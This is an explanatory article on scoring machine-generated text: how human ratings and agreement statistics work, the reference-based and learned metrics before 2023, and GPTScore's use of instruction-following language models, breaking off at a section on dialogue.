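# Using large language models to grade generated text: the 2023 shift from reference-based metrics to model judgement

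## What a score for generated text is, and how a score is tested

Automatic evaluation of generated text uses one computer program to score the quality of text that another has written, such as a translation, a summary of a news article or a reply in a conversation. Developers often need these scores to check whether a new version of a system is better than the last, because asking people would take days and cost money for every comparison. For about two decades, most scoring programs compared the text with one that a person had written for the purpose. Early in 2023, three methods, GPTScore, GEMBA and G-Eval, instead used a general-purpose large language model with written instructions to score the text. In several tests, their scores agreed with human opinion better than the older programs' scores did. However, agreement can be measured in several ways, and some of them can give very different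 results, so it helps to know how people rate text and how researchers compare two sets of ratings.

### Many good answers

Translation has no answer key like that of a multiple-choice exam, because the set of correct answers for each input is large and usually unknown (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021, *Experts, Errors, and Context*). *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian sentence *Non parliamo italiano*, which can be correctly translated as "We don't speak Italian" or "None of us speaks Italian". Its example of a bad translation, "I don't speak Spanish!", shares more words with the first correct version than the second correct version does. The problem is greater in conversation, where a good reply to "How was your weekend?" could be about almost anything.

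The source is the text that a system starts from, such as the sentence to translate, the article to summarise or the conversation so far. A reference is a human-written example of a good output, with which a metric (any program or formula that produces a score) can compare the generated text. Overlap metrics such as BLEU count the words the two texts share, while learned metrics such as COMET are neural models trained on human ratings. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) point out in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that reference-based scoring of either kind is only as good as the references, and that many tasks need several references per source. Reference-free scoring uses only the source and the generated text. In translation, it is called quality estimation.

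A score also needs a criterion, the single quality being judged, such as fluency (whether the text is well written and grammatical) or accuracy (whether it gets the content right). *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) covers 22 criteria, including whether a chatbot has a likeable personality. A summary can be fluent but false, so a high score on one criterion does not guarantee a high score on another.

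### What a language model does

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers have trained on a great mass of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. From it the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and so on to the end of the answer. The probability of a whole continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

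$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $m$ for the number of tokens in the continuation. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the continuation has probability 0.02. The formula also applies to text the model did not write, so a likelihood score can be based on the probability the model assigns to someone else's summary. Alternatively, the model can write its verdict, such as the number 85, as ordinary output.

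Temperature controls how a language model picks tokens. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Higher settings allow less probable tokens, so the same prompt may produce an 80 on one run and a 90 on the next. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) reran one of their GPT-3.5 set-ups at temperature zero and got the same answers.

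After this kind of training, a model continues text but has no particular tendency to follow requests. Given "Score this translation from 0 to 100", it may well continue with another exam question. Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with good responses, often followed by training on people's ratings of the model's answers. The model then usually follows the instructions in the prompt, which is an ability that an LLM judge relies on heavily when it outputs its own score.

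### How people rate text

Researchers test a metric by measuring how well its scores agree with human ratings, a process called meta-evaluation. The test depends on the quality of those ratings, and good ones are hard to get.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) released a dataset that is now a common standard for summaries. It contains ratings of summaries that 16 models produced for 100 news articles. According to *WIDAR* (2022), a later paper that used the data, three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences hang together), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency, and relevance (whether the summary picks out what matters). One summary, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, ended a sentence with the word "camera" three times over. The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency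 and 1.7 for fluency, which seems about right, since its facts were correct but its prose was broken. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. A metric that sharply separated consistency from fluency would do well when tested against the experts' ratings, but only moderately against the crowd workers'.

Translation has its own rating protocols, mostly developed around WMT, a yearly machine translation conference that runs contests for both translation systems and metrics. From 2017 its standard was direct assessment, in which a rater reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. This is fast and requires no special training. Freitag and colleagues tested this method by having professional translators re-rate output from the 2020 contest. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers' ranking of systems correlated negatively with the professionals' ranking. The crowd workers had placed a human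 translation last of the nine entries they scored, while the professionals placed both human translations at the top by a wide margin. Most automatic metrics of the time agreed with the professionals better than the contest's own human scores did. A metric's reported agreement "with humans" therefore depends heavily on who those humans were.

The professionals in that study used MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics. An MQM rater gives no overall score. The rater highlights each error in the translation, assigns it a category (a mistranslation, an omission, a grammar mistake) and a severity, and the score follows by arithmetic:

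$$\text{penalty} = 5 \times \text{major errors} + 1 \times \text{minor errors}$$

Raters treat a sentence or short passage as one unit, called a segment. A segment with one major and two minor errors gets a penalty of 7 points, and a perfect segment gets 0. Some papers write the penalties as negative numbers so that higher is still better. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the power to tell systems apart. They also made two exceptions, giving a minor punctuation error a penalty of 0.1 and a hopelessly garbled segment a penalty of 25.

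MQM needs trained experts, and its penalties grow with the length of the text, so a long paragraph looks worse than a short one of the same quality. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a compromise, ESA. The rater marks errors as minor or major, without categories, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. In their English-German experiment, the typical annotator needed 34 seconds per paragraph with ESA and 49 with MQM, and the ESA ranking of systems matched an independent set of MQM ratings as well as the MQM ranking did. WMT has since adopted ESA on a large scale. In WMT's latest standard version (2026), the rater sees three systems' translations at once. *In the Blind* (2026), a paper on substitutes for human references, counts 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in that year's ratings.

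Both protocols favour accuracy. Freitag and colleagues found that major errors, most of them errors of meaning, largely determine an MQM score. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) argues that this assessment is incomplete now that good systems rarely get the meaning wrong. A metric that judges style well gets little credit for it when tested against such scores.

### Raters disagree, and that sets a ceiling

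Experienced raters can disagree widely with each other and with their own earlier ratings. Kocmi and colleagues hired professionals with MQM experience to repeat ratings that WMT had already collected. The new raters marked an average of 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's raters had marked 3.37 on the same translations. When annotators marked the same documents again two months later, only 29% of their error marks overlapped with their earlier ones, and only 8% also matched in severity and detailed category. The study covers one language pair and a few dozen people, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

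Errors in human ratings limit the accuracy any metric can be shown to achieve. Suppose a contest yields 100 pairs of systems and the human ratings put 6 of them in the wrong order. A metric that got every true order right would score 94%, and one that scored higher would have to share some of the raters' mistakes. Kocmi and Federmann therefore describe 100% accuracy as impossible to obtain. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommends that researchers estimate the upper bound and report it beside the results. Without it, readers can't tell whether 90% is close to the best possible score or well below it.

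The two groups of professionals in the study by Kocmi and colleagues put 94.9% of the pairs of systems in the same order, even though they differed sixfold in the number of errors they marked. Much of the disagreement over single segments cancels out in an average over a couple of hundred of them. Researchers in this field therefore distinguish system-level from segment-level agreement. At the system level, they average each system's scores over the whole test set and check whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. At the segment level, they compare metric and human scores for individual outputs. Segment-level agreement is usually far lower, and a metric can do very well at one level and poorly at the other.

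Segment-level figures are commonly computed in two ways, so it matters which one a paper used. The first correlates metric scores with human scores across different systems' outputs for the same source, then averages over sources. The second pools all outputs and computes a single correlation. Fu and colleagues used the first for summaries and translations and the second for dialogue. Pooling can raise the correlation of a metric whose scores reflect how hard each source is, but this does not help in choosing between two translations of the same sentence.

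### Measuring agreement

Suppose people and a metric have both scored three translation systems:

| System | Average human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.81 |
| B | 75 | 0.83 |
| C | 60 | 0.70 |

The usual statistics all work even though the two scales differ. Pearson correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Here it is 0.93. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of raw scores. The human ranks are 1, 2, 3 and the metric's are 2, 1, 3, which gives 0.5.

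Kendall correlation, written $\tau$ (tau), looks at pairs. A pair is concordant if people and the metric put its two members in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The metric ranks A and B above C, as people do, but unlike people it ranks B above A. Two pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so $\tau$ is 1/3, or 0.33. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, which here is 2/3. It carries the same information as $\tau$ on a different scale. Random guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of about 0.5 and a $\tau$ of about 0.

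The same six numbers therefore give 0.93, 0.5, 0.33 or 0.67, depending on the statistic. The 0.93 comes mostly from system C, which lies far below the others on both scales. Pearson correlation is known to be sensitive to such outliers. People mostly use a metric to choose between two systems, so it is more natural to test the metric on pairs. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) based its evaluation on differences between pairs of systems, and WMT adopted pairwise accuracy for its metrics contest the same year.

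Pairwise accuracy has an obvious crudeness, however. Getting A and B the wrong way round costs as much when they are practically equal as when one is far better. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, answered with soft pairwise accuracy, which takes account of how sure each side is. For each pair of systems $i$ and $j$ they shuffle the segment scores between the two at random, many times over, and record how often chance alone gives $i$ a lead at least as large as the real one. This fraction, the p-value, is near 0 if $i$ is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and about 0.5 if the two are level. Each pair then earns

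$$1 - |p^{h}_{ij} - p^{m}_{ij}|$$

where $p^h$ comes from the human ratings and $p^m$ from the metric, and soft pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs. Say people have A ahead of B only narrowly, with $p^h = 0.3$, and the metric has B ahead by a hair, with $p^m = 0.6$. The pair earns 0.7 where pairwise accuracy would give it nothing. If the other two pairs are clear-cut on both sides, the total comes to 0.90 instead of 0.67. The softer measure also separates metrics better. On the English-German data of 2022, pairwise accuracy could find only 11 different values for 21 metrics, and soft pairwise accuracy gave each its own.

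### The trouble with ties

Segment-level scores are often tied. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that 53% of the pairs of English-German translations in the 2022 data had equal MQM scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. LLM judges also produce many ties, because they tend to reuse a few round numbers.

Say people rank three translations strictly, first, second, third, and a judge scores them 95, 95 and 90. Two pairs are concordant, none is discordant, and the judge has left one tied ($T_m = 1$). One version of Kendall's $\tau$, which WMT used for years, counts such a tie as an error:

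$$\tau = \frac{C - D - T_m}{C + D + T_m} = \frac{2 - 0 - 1}{3} = 0.33$$

The version known as $\tau_b$ makes a milder adjustment. With $T_h$ for pairs that only the human scores tie, of which there are none here,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2 \times 3}} = 0.82$$

A third version, which WMT used in 2013, ignores ties and gives the same judge output a perfect 1. Two papers that both report "Kendall's tau" may therefore not be comparable, particularly if one tests an LLM judge and the other tests a metric with long decimal scores that rarely tie.

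None of these versions gives a metric credit for tying two translations that people also find equally good. Deutsch and colleagues proposed counting a pair as correct if the metric orders it as people do, or ties it when people do. The judge above would get 2/3, or 3/3 if people had also found the first two translations equally good. Because metrics that score to many decimal places rarely produce exact ties, they added tie calibration, which treats two scores as equal if the difference between them is within a threshold. The resulting measure, tie-calibrated accuracy, uses the threshold at which the metric does best.

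Lavie and colleagues report that the 2025 contest, like the one before it, used soft pairwise accuracy at the system level and tie-calibrated accuracy at the segment level. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, the 2026 contest kept soft pairwise accuracy but switched to Pairwise Difference Pearson for segments. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) had introduced this measure in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* because tie-calibrated accuracy treats a trivial difference between two translations like a huge one. Pairwise Difference Pearson computes a single Pearson correlation over all the differences between scores for translations of the same source, though it remains sensitive to extreme outliers. As evidence for the measure, Dilanni and Deutsch cite the 2023 English-German data, for which WMT had collected two extra rounds of human ratings. When scored as if they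 were metrics, those ratings ranked 5th and 8th under tie-calibrated accuracy, behind several automatic metrics, and 1st and 2nd under the new measure. This is an improvement if, as they openly assume, people still rate translations better than metrics do.

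## Automatic scoring before 2023

### Counting shared words

In 2002, people could take weeks or months to rate a set of translations, while developers changed their systems daily. *BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM, proposed a quick substitute that scores a translation by how closely it matches one or more reference translations. BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The sentence "people like foreign cars" contains four 1-grams, three 2-grams, two 3-grams and one 4-gram.

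For each n-gram length, BLEU computes a precision, the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in a reference. If every repeat counted, the nonsense translation "the the the the the the the" would score 7/7 for single words against the reference "The cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting each word at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the precision falls to 2/7.

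Clipping doesn't help with translations that are too short. The two words "of the" would get full marks against any reference that contains them. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. With $p_n$ for the clipped precision at length $n$, $c$ for the total length of the translations in the test set and $r$ for the total length of the references,

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{1-r/c}\right)$$

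A set of translations that is 20% shorter than the references loses about 22% of its score.

An example from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, exposes the main weakness. The reference is "people like foreign cars". One candidate means nearly the same thing and the other doesn't. With n-grams only up to length 2, to keep the arithmetic short, the scores are:

| Candidate | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | BP | Score |
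|---|---|---|---|---|
| consumers prefer imported cars | 1/4 | 0/3 | 1 | 0 |
| people like visiting places abroad | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.32 |

The correct paraphrase scores 0. With the usual four n-gram lengths, both candidates would score 0, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Programs that apply BLEU to single sentences usually add a small constant to avoid this.

Papineni and colleagues knew that scores for single sentences would often differ from human opinion. They expected the differences to cancel out over a whole test set, particularly with several references by translators with different styles. In their test, BLEU ranked three commercial systems and two human translators in the same order as the human judges did. The scores were far apart, however, ranging from 0.05 for the worst system to 0.26 for the better translator. Developers later needed to rank systems of similar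 quality, which is much harder.

ROUGE, a family of formulas from 2004, became the usual choice for summaries. Its basic version measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the summary, instead of precision. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. chrF, from 2015, compares runs of characters, so "car" gets partial credit when the reference has "cars". All three kinds of metric need references but no training, and run almost instantly on any computer.

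### The failure in dialogue

Researchers soon used BLEU to score chatbots as well, although good replies vary even more than good translations do. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared those scores with human judgements. In its opening example, someone suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something more active. The model's reply is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies are sensible, but they have no words in common, so the model's BLEU score is 0.

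The team took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation came with five possible replies: one picked at random, three from different dialogue models and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5, and the team discarded the ratings of two who agreed poorly with the rest. When the team split the remaining raters randomly into two groups, the groups' ratings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95. On Twitter, the metric that correlated best with the human ratings was BLEU with n-grams up to length 2, at 0.36, while ROUGE reached 0.12. On the Ubuntu chats, no metric's correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

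Even the correlation of 0.36 may be inflated. It fell to 0.20 when the team removed punctuation and very common words, which carry little meaning. One hundred replies per dataset, with one reference per conversation, are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, but sampling error can't explain the gap between 0.36 and 0.95.

Liu and colleagues also tested metrics based on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. On the Ubuntu chats, these metrics separated seemingly good models from weak ones with narrow margins of error, but their scores had no measurable relation to the human ratings. So a clear and repeatable difference in scores is not evidence of a difference in quality unless someone has checked the metric against human ratings on that kind of text.

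### Comparing meanings instead of words

Those early embeddings gave a word the same vector wherever it appeared. BERTScore uses BERT, a neural network that computes a vector for each token from the whole sentence around it, so "bank" gets different vectors in a text about rivers and a text about loans. For each token of the reference, the program finds the most similar token in the candidate translation, then averages the similarities:

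$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \cos(u_i, v_j)$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector of the reference's $i$-th token, $v_j$ is that of the candidate's $j$-th token, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the reference. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way. The formula gives recall. Precision is calculated the same way for the candidate's tokens, and the final score combines the two. In the example about cars, "imported" can match "foreign" closely, although BLEU treats them as different words.

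BERTScore needs a reference and a pre-trained network, but it has no training stage of its own. Zhang and colleagues did use WMT's 2016 human ratings to choose which layer of the network to take the vectors from. On the 2018 data, BERTScore's system-level correlation with human ratings was higher than BLEU's in 13 of 14 translation directions. In the other, Turkish to English, it was 0.50 against BLEU's 0.66, though that comparison covered only five systems. A more basic limitation is that BERTScore still measures similarity to a reference, so a good reply that says something different from the reference will score poorly however well the vectors capture its meaning.

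### Learning from human ratings

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) built a learned metric by training BERT to predict a human rating from the reference and the translation together. This was difficult because there were few ratings to train on, only 5,360 rated translations for the 2017 contest data.

BLEURT trained on synthetic examples before it learned from human ratings. Software altered 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by replacing words, deleting words, or translating the text into another language and back. This produced about 6.5 million pairs of original and altered text. Existing programs labelled each pair, for example with its BERTScore and an estimate of whether one text implied the other, and BLEURT learned to predict these labels.

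The synthetic stage mattered most for what Sellam and colleagues call quality drift. As translation systems improve, a metric trained on old ratings has to score translations that are better than any in its training data. Sellam and colleagues imitated this by training BLEURT mainly on poor translations and testing it on good ones. Even a moderate imbalance made BLEURT agree with human ratings less than BLEU did if the synthetic stage was left out. BLEURT with the synthetic stage stayed ahead of BLEU and BERTScore except in the most extreme setting, where only 12% of the training ratings were left. Agreement with human ratings still fell for every metric as the test translations got better.

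BLEURT was an English-only metric at first, and it ignored the source. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, used a multilingual network to turn the source, the translation and the reference into one vector each. In the main design, a smaller network then predicts a human score from the products and differences of these vectors. The team trained three versions on different kinds of human judgement:

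- 173,000 translations with human corrections, from which they calculated how much editing each one had needed
- 12,000 translations of customer-support messages with MQM ratings
- WMT's rankings of pairs of translations from 2017 and 2018, for which they used a design that places the better translation closer to the source and the reference

On the 2019 contest data, the version trained on rankings had the best segment-level agreement in seven of the eight language pairs with English as the source. For English to German, its Kendall correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.25 for BLEU and 0.37 for the better of two BERTScore variants. The MQM version was best for English to Russian, despite its small training set.

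For Gujarati and Kazakh, the editing and MQM versions both scored slightly below BERTScore, although the paper describes all three versions as better than the older metrics across the board. Neither version's training ratings covered these two languages, but they didn't cover Finnish or Chinese either, and both versions did well on those. Developers therefore can't count on a learned metric to work in a language without training ratings, though it sometimes does.

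The 2022 WMT metrics contest gave the clearest comparison of old and new metrics. In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) ranked every metric on 201 tests against expert MQM ratings. The tests covered three language pairs and four kinds of text (news, social media, online shopping and conversation), at both system and segment level. A metric with an average rank of 1 would have been in the top group on every test.

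| Metric | How it works | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX XXL | learned | 1.20 |
| COMET-22 | learned | 1.32 |
| BLEURT-20 | learned | 1.91 |
| COMETKiwi | learned, reference-free | 2.70 |
| BERTScore | matches embeddings | 3.88 |
| chrF | overlap of characters | 4.70 |
| BLEU | overlap of words | 5.31 |

BLEU came last of the 13 reference-based metrics, and the paper's subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU". COMETKiwi did better than BERTScore and BLEU without using a reference. The winner, MetricX XXL, was a very large multilingual language model that its developers had fine-tuned on several kinds of human translation ratings and on ratings of summaries. Learned metrics also led on all four kinds of text, which answered a common worry that they would do poorly outside news, the source of most of their training ratings. The case against overlap metrics looked settled in 2022, though they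 did unexpectedly well in the 2025 contest.

Most of the metrics, including learned ones, agreed less well with the raters when the comparison included human translations as well as machine output. COMET-22 was one of two exceptions. Sellam and colleagues had found the same weakness with their artificial imbalance, and it gets more serious as systems approach human quality.

### Using the probability of the text

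Another group of metrics used likelihood scores, which required no human ratings. A model trained to write good translations should assign a higher probability to a good translation than to a bad one, so the probability can serve as the score. *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (2020) introduced Prism, which uses a multilingual translation model to compute how probable the system's translation is as a "translation" of the reference into the same language. This in effect measures how well the system's translation paraphrases the reference. Training such a model requires a large collection of translated sentences.

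Prism did comparatively well on strong systems. Among the top four English-German systems of 2019, its correlation with human ratings was 0.28, while BLEU's was −0.37 and BERTScore's was −0.72. With only four systems, these figures mainly show how hard it was to rank the best ones. Prism was less dependable without a reference. When it computed the translation's probability from the source instead, its correlation for English to Gujarati fell from 0.86 to −0.70.

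Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, avoided training a model from scratch. They used BART, a freely available model that its developers had trained to reconstruct damaged text. The score is the average log probability of the tokens of one text $y$ given another text $x$:

$$\text{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give a score of −1.30, and scores closer to zero are better. The choice of $x$ and $y$ determines what the score measures. The probability of a summary given the article reflects whether the summary follows from the article, while the probability of the reference given the summary reflects how much of the reference's content the summary covers.

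BARTScore beat the best existing metrics in 16 of 22 tests, across translation, summaries and short descriptions generated from data. In one test, the task was to pick the factually correct sentence from two summary sentences. BARTScore, using a version of BART further trained on news summaries, was right 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for people.

The method was also sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues tried adding short phrases to the text and found that "such as" worked best on the 2018 translation data. On the 2019 data, the phrase raised the German-English correlation from 0.205 to 0.238, which put BARTScore ahead of COMET, but it made almost no difference in the other six language pairs. It is hard to see why it should improve a judgement of translation quality.

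BARTScore was weaker at judging systems that build summaries by copying whole sentences from the article, probably because a copied sentence has a high probability given the article whether or not it is important. BARTScore also did poorly at judging factual accuracy in a set of highly condensed, one-sentence summaries, where its correlation with human ratings was at most 0.18, compared with 0.74 on longer news summaries.

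Another limitation is that one probability has to stand for several criteria. For SummEval, the developers used the probability of the summary given the article as the score for coherence, consistency and fluency. The summary about the palace guard was accurate but badly written, so it would have needed two different scores.

### Separate scores for separate criteria

Dialogue researchers had already begun to score separate aspects of quality. USR (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) needs neither a reference nor human ratings. It trains several models on ordinary conversations, uses them to measure qualities such as whether a reply is natural or interesting, and combines the results with adjustable weights. FED, published by the same researchers that year, uses an existing conversation model without further training. It computes the probability of certain follow-up remarks, on the assumption that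 a pleased comment is more likely after a good reply and a confused one after a bad reply. However, someone has to think up suitable remarks for every criterion, and some criteria have no obvious ones.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, found a more general way to specify a criterion. Their metric, UniEval, turns each one into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The model receives the question along with the text, and the score is the probability of "Yes" as a share of the two possible answers:

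$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

UniEval is based on T5, a moderately sized language model that couldn't answer such questions reliably without further training. Its developers first trained it on about 185,000 general yes-or-no examples, such as whether one statement follows from another. They then made 30,000 training examples for each criterion from human-written texts, leaving half intact as good examples and damaging the rest to make bad ones. For fluency, they repeated, deleted or shuffled some words. For consistency, they swapped names, altered numbers or replaced words with their opposites.

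They tested UniEval on SummEval with Spearman correlations computed across the summaries of each article:

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| BARTScore | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| UniEval | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The metrics that compare a summary with a reference do best on relevance, because the reference is one person's selection of what matters. BERTScore is the weakest of the four on consistency, which depends on the article, and BERTScore doesn't use the article. UniEval agrees most with the experts on every criterion, though even a correlation of 0.58 leaves a lot of disagreement.

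The gain was larger in dialogue. On Topical-Chat, a set of rated replies, UniEval's average correlation was 0.58, against 0.40 for USR and 0.27 for BERTScore. The comparison if anything favoured USR, since Zhong and colleagues used whichever of its scores agreed best with people on each criterion. They also tried a question that was not in UniEval's training data, "Is this an understandable response in the dialogue?", and got a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.33 for USR. This was early evidence that changing only the instructions could produce a usable score for a new criterion.

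The synthetic examples were the weak point. Deleting an unimportant phrase may leave a sentence fluent, but the result still counted as a bad example in the training data. Some qualities are also much harder to damage by rule than fluency. For example, no obvious way of shuffling a reply's words makes it less tactful without changing anything else. The tests covered only English.

Translation researchers had much less need for such workarounds by late 2022. Entrants in that year's WMT metrics contest could use direct assessments from four earlier contests and MQM ratings from two, and the learned metrics that led the contest relied on this data. Dialogue and most other kinds of text had no comparable data. SummEval's 1,600 rated summaries were enough to test a metric but far too few to train one as COMET's developers had done. A developer who wanted to score a new quality in a new kind of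 text could pay for thousands of ratings, invent rules for damaging good examples, or reword a question for UniEval and hope that it scored the new quality accurately.

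## GPTScore: scoring text by its probability under an instruction

UniEval could score a new criterion when given a new question, but only because its developers had already trained it on many synthetic examples. In February 2023, Fu and colleagues tried to get the same flexibility without any training. GPTScore is a likelihood score, like BARTScore, but it uses language models that can follow written instructions. The instruction names the criterion, so in principle a developer can score a new criterion just by writing a new instruction.

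### How the score works

Say a developer wants to know how fluent a summary is. The prompt needs a description of the task, which here is to summarise a text, and a definition of the criterion. Fu and colleagues define fluency with the question "Is the generated text well-written and grammatical?" A template then combines the task and the criterion with the article and the finished summary:

> Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text: [article]
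>
> Tl;dr [summary]

"Tl;dr" is internet slang for "too long; didn't read". People often put it before a summary, so a model trained on web text should predict a summary after it. To score coherence, the developer asks for "a coherent summary" instead and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The developer can also start the prompt with a few other texts and their summaries as examples.

The prompt looks like a request to write a summary, but the model doesn't write anything. The program feeds it the whole prompt, including the summary, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each of the summary's tokens. The score is a weighted sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

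$$\text{GPTScore}(h \mid d, a, S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p\big(h_t \mid h_{<t},\, T(d, a, S)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the text to score, with $m$ tokens, and $w_t$ is the weight of token $t$. The template $T$ combines the task description $d$, the definition of the criterion $a$ and the source or reference $S$.

A high score means only that the summary is a likely continuation of a request for a fluent summary; the model never states a grade. The score has no fixed scale, so a value of −0.7 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another summary of the same article.

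For translation, GPTScore treats scoring as a paraphrasing task, as Prism did. The instruction is to rewrite the reference, and "In other words" connects the reference to the translation. GPTScore can also swap the two and compute the probability of the reference given the translation. Either way, it still needs a human-written reference.

### The effect of length

The weights matter more than they may seem to. Take two texts, one with three tokens and one with six:

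| Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Mean of logs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 | −1.83 | −0.61 |
| 0.6 for each of six tokens | −3.06 | −0.51 |

The short text scores higher if we use the sum, and the long one if we use the mean. Fu and colleagues give every token the same weight but don't specify whether it is 1, which gives the sum, or $1/m$, which gives the mean that BARTScore uses.

The sum and the mean of the token log probabilities are both biased. A log probability is never above zero, so an extra token can't raise the sum, and a summary that adds an important fact will score lower. Predictable words raise the mean. After "the United States of", the word "America" is almost certain, so spelling out the full name can raise a summary's mean without improving the summary.

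### Results for summaries and translations

The experiments covered 19 models, from a version of FLAN-T5 with 80 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The test data came from nine collections of rated texts and covered 22 criteria. Fu and colleagues report 37 datasets because they count each criterion in each collection separately. Because GPT-3 was expensive to run, they tested on random samples of the data. Their published code has separate switches for the instruction and the examples, so the effect of each is easy to isolate.

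On SummEval, the Spearman correlations with human ratings were:

| Criterion | Best BARTScore variant | GPTScore, no instruction | GPTScore, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.425 | 0.380 | 0.402 |
| Consistency | 0.370 | 0.404 | 0.414 |
| Fluency | 0.405 | 0.358 | 0.372 |
| Relevance | 0.359 | 0.313 | 0.322 |

The GPTScore columns are averages over all 19 models, so the better models scored above these figures. Still, the instruction added only 0.01 to 0.02, and the average model beat the best BARTScore variant only on consistency. Fu and colleagues did not test UniEval, which had the best published results on this dataset a few months earlier.

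On Newsroom, another collection of news summaries, the instruction changed the average correlations by at most 0.005, and the plain version of BARTScore came within 0.02 of those averages. Like BARTScore, GPTScore did poorly at judging the factual accuracy of highly condensed summaries. The best of the 19 models reached a correlation of 0.29 on these summaries, and the average was 0.20. In a test of how much of the reference's content a summary covers, the simplest version of ROUGE, which counts matching single words, reached 0.46, while GPTScore with the instruction averaged 0.40.

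GPTScore's main attraction is that users can choose the criterion, so small gains from the instruction are a problem. It gives a separate score for each criterion, where BARTScore often gave one score for several, but these scores are all probabilities of the same text given the same article, so they will tend to be similar. A direct test would be to swap the instructions and see whether the fluency prompt predicts fluency ratings better than the coherence prompt does. Beating a prompt with no instruction is much weaker evidence that the choice of criterion matters, since the instruction might help just by making the task clearer.

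Model size mattered surprisingly little in some of these tests. The smallest FLAN-T5, given an instruction, scored 0.38 on consistency, higher than every version of BARTScore.

For translation, the team used Chinese-English output from the 2020 contest with MQM ratings. Here the examples helped more than the instruction did. The average correlation for fluency was 0.10 with neither, 0.11 with the instruction and 0.16 with both. The corresponding figures for overall quality were 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33. The benefit of examples varied greatly by model. With text-davinci-001, one of the two largest GPT-3 models, the correlation for overall quality rose from 0.33 with no examples to 0.39 with twelve. With text-davinci-003, a later model of the same size, it stayed at 0.33. A single example made the smallest GPT-3 model slightly worse at judging both accuracy and fluency, perhaps because one example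 doesn't show well what good translations have in common.

### Dialogue, and the effect of feedback tuning

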